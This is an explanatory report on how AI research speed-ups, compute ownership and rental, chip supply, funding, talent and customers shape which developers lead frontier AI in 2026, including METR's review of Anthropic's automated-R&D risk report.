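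Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that AI was probably more than doubling what Anthropic's researchers could do, because the company's code output had risen eightfold. If coding had taken half their time and the other half could not be shortened, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI had also sped up their other work, or that people were writing less important code. One reader objected that faster coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

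When the leading developer speeds up, the effect on its followers' lag depends on whether they speed up too. Suppose they are four months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If they continue at their old pace, they will be eight months behind a year later. If they also double their pace, the lag falls to two months, because they cover the same distance in half the time.

Followers can get part of the speed-up by renting the leader's public models or running open-weight ones. The leader's remaining advantage comes from its unreleased models and from having enough compute to run many copies of them and test their ideas. The time between a model's first internal use and its release therefore matters more than before, because only the leader has the better research tool during that period.

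### What Anthropic redacted

The public can't check most of the evidence for METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted evidence. It also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the uncertainty.

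Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

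The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

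Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the company's lead rests partly on knowledge that rivals could use, because the details would not help them much if they lacked only chips.

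## Who owns the compute, and whether renting it evens the field

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips, so Anthropic's lead doesn't come from owning them. The companies that own the most AI compute are therefore not always the ones that use it to build frontier models.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs itself. The totals include delivered chips that were not yet switched on and exclude chips smuggled into China.

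Hyperscalers rent much of this compute to other companies and use much of the rest to choose which posts and adverts to show their users. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, merged with SpaceX in February 2026.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
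|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its known data centres |

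Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI had from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity it disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same answer. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

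Epoch AI bases its estimate for DeepMind on the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had running. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That averages 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide mainly because of those two guesses.

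Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at around 16 million, so the five used well under half. The hyperscalers' 71% is therefore a better measure of who can decide where chips go than of who controls frontier AI.

### More compute, but not always a better model

In 2026, the amount of compute these developers had was a poor guide to how their models ranked. On 2 September, two Claude models led a widely used index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and a Meta model came third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Six weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was third with 56 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sixth with 53,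 according to Liu's *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (2026). In mid-November, Artificial Analysis tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon and ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic ranked first on all three dates, although it had perhaps two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. The order below it changed within weeks, much faster than anyone can build a data centre. But the compute estimates were up to eleven months old when the rankings were made, and both companies had been adding chips quickly. The rankings are also only a rough guide to usefulness. Liu quotes programmers who found Muse Wonder much worse in practice than its scores suggested.

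Meta has twice tried to build a leading model with a great deal of compute. By late 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but Llama 4 disappointed people the following year. Mark Zuckerberg then rebuilt the AI team by recruiting researchers at great expense and investing about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company whose founder came to lead the new laboratory. He told an interviewer that the new team did well because it was small and talented and had a lot of compute for each researcher. Meta's recovery shows that a rich company can afford to fail and try again, but not whether staff or hardware mattered more, because Meta improved both at the same time.

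Within 17 months of its founding in 2023, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had produced one of the world's top three models. By mid-May 2026 its team for the initial stage of training had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to two other sites more than ten miles away. The network was ageing and the building contained several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX rented the data centre to Anthropic instead.

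Compute looks necessary for a lead, though it is clearly not sufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each had something like a million H100-equivalents or more before their models reached the top places in autumn 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close with much less compute.

### What keeps a lead in compute in place

The most obvious barrier is money. Liu reports that Meta executives estimate a one-gigawatt cluster costs $50 billion to $60 billion up front, or about $15 billion a year to run. Meta expects to make $130 billion to $145 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. Worldwide, spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading it.

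A newcomer who raised that much would still have to wait, because developers sign contracts years ahead and new data centres need electricity. Asianet Newsable reported that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency named grid connection delays as a limit on growth, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity. A company that already has a connected site keeps its advantage over equally well-funded rivals until they have one too.

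Chip supply is concentrated as well. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. Nvidia says slightly over half of its data-centre revenue comes from its five largest customers, which Epoch AI takes to be the five hyperscalers. When chips are scarce, a small developer has to compete with these companies for them.

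American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, regardless of price. Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China, such as the H800 and H20, to comply with the rules. Chinese developers can also use Huawei's chips or rent compute abroad. Investment can't remove a legal limit, so the controls probably make an American lead in compute last longer than high prices alone would. The controls have had less visible effect on models, since the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones.

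### The price of renting

Renting lets a developer avoid most of the up-front cost. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a newer site. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, writes that the company had been limiting subscribers' use at busy times of day. A developer short of compute can therefore lose customers even while its models are the best available.

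Google, the largest owner of compute, also rents it. It will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $11.50 an hour per chip. In August 2025, one of Nvidia's best chips, the GB300, rented for $3.96 an hour on a long contract. Rental prices have since risen by about 30%, which would put the GB300 at a little over $5. Google therefore seems to be paying more than twice the usual rate, although its contract also covers other computing resources.

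Epoch AI roughly estimates that Google's own chips cost it less than $1 an hour per H100-equivalent. Google pays SpaceX around $4.60 for the same capacity, if SpaceX is supplying chips of the GB300's generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The extra cost of renting is usually smaller, since ordinary long-term contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in 2025. But a company that designs its own chips can still do more research per dollar than one that rents.

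Renting has evened the field between Anthropic and the hyperscalers far more than between Anthropic and everyone else, because smaller developers can rent only a fraction as much compute. The start-up Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). At Google's price, that would cover about 18,000 chips, or 45,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The $100 million American programme of regional computing hubs for researchers would pay for just over three days of Google's contract.

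### Why owners rent to rivals

An idle chip earns nothing and loses value every month. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX's AI business had $818 million in revenue and an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's payments alone come to $3.75 billion a quarter. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue by renting compute to those two companies. SpaceX would have had little reason to rent out those chips if it had expected to overtake Anthropic with them. They were evidently worth more to a company with better models and more customers.

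A company that rents compute from a rival still depends on that rival's plans. Either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for its share offering (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk has called the arrangement short-term and said that SpaceX might take the capacity back. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace a data centre that other companies need years to build.

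Using several suppliers reduces this danger, because no single supplier can easily shut out a developer that can pay if others want its business. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models of its own. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

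Chips designed in-house have helped create that choice. Google's own chips make up about three quarters of its computing capacity, and Amazon's Trainium chips probably accounted for around half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. These chips weaken Nvidia's hold on the market but strengthen Google and Amazon, which were already among the largest owners of compute.

Falling prices should help followers too. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer who waits can buy the same computing power for less. In 2026, however, demand grew so fast that rental prices rose instead. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the main cause. In its simple illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years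 and over 80% after five. They could rent all of it, so use could become much more concentrated even if ownership hardly changed.

### Will only a few developers survive?

Korinek and Vipra argue that the economics of AI models favour a few large companies. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so a developer with many customers has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, which gives a general model an advantage over many specialised ones.

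The cost of staying at the frontier is also rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for training frontier systems roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $24 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year to keep up, so the market can support six. If the cost of keeping up triples each year while that surplus only doubles, there is room for four developers a year later and two the year after that. If the surplus also triples each year, all six can stay. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

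Their own evidence shows how quickly a lead can disappear. In September 2023 they described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and people comparing answers preferred the best model to the fourth-best only 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Competition was still strong two years later, when Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that a small Meta model matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

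A market with low prices today can still become a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years before one or a few companies won. Some AI developers have already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of frontier models. They also expect a company with better internal models to improve its next one faster, and METR's findings at Anthropic make this more plausible.

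Even if only a few companies can train frontier models, many more can compete to build products with them. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Joshua Gans divides AI into connected markets for training data, the data users enter and the predictions models produce. A company could dominate one of these markets without controlling the others. For example, a hospital or manufacturer has records that no AI developer can easily obtain, and can use them with whichever model is cheapest. The wave of small start-ups after ChatGPT's release also suggests that newcomers can still enter the market for AI products, since very few of those firms trained their own models.

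That openness depends on having several suppliers who treat customers fairly. A model developer can enter its customers' markets or give some of them early access, as OpenAI did when it let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before others. An owner of compute can also buy a successful product, as SpaceX did with the coding tool Cursor. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the acquisition among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Cursor shows that a newcomer could build a valuable product without training a frontier model, though such a product may not stay independent.

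### Where the venture capital went

OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. This is strong evidence that money for frontier AI is concentrated, and it helps explain how two companies that own few chips can rent so many.

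OpenAI and Anthropic can take a larger share of start-up funding without other start-ups raising any less. Suppose the others raise $100 billion in six months, the same amount as before, while OpenAI and Anthropic raise $160 billion. The two then have 62% of the total. To tell whether they crowded others out, one would need to know how much the others would have raised without them. Much of the money also goes straight to the companies that own the chips, some of which have invested in the two companies. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

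The share reflects investors' expectations, which can change. In the weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios described growing doubts about whether expensive closed models could stay dominant, though it also recalled similar fears after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 that came to little. A loss of confidence would hurt renters sooner than owners. Google could keep using its own chips, while a developer that relies on new funding to pay its rent might have to give up the chips it uses.

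### People, data and customers

Judging by Meta and SpaceXAI, skilled researchers are at least as important as chips, but companies can lose them more easily. Meta returned to near the top in about 14 months by recruiting, and xAI lost most of a key team in a year. Talent and compute also attract each other. Korinek and Vipra note that developers use access to chips to recruit, which makes it harder for a company with few chips to hire the people who could make better use of the chips it has.

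User data seems to matter less than people once expected. Meta could train on posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X, yet Anthropic overtook both without a social network. Korinek and Vipra say user data is not the main reason models improve, and cite work by Gans showing that a follower can catch up if each piece of data adds less than the one before. Access to public text may be becoming a bigger obstacle for newcomers, since 79% of American news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI from collecting their articles.

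Customers provide the money for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the second quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. This is good evidence for part of the loop in which better models attract customers, whose money pays for infrastructure. But Anthropic entered the loop with less compute than OpenAI, so a developer doesn't need the most chips to start it.

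A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals in late 2024, even though their models were about as good. Habit and distribution both help. Google and Microsoft can put AI into the email and office software people already use, which a new developer can't do without their agreement. Businesses appear more willing to switch than consumers. OpenAI's technology accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, counting Microsoft's products, but Epoch AI now agrees with an outside estimate that puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among business customers.
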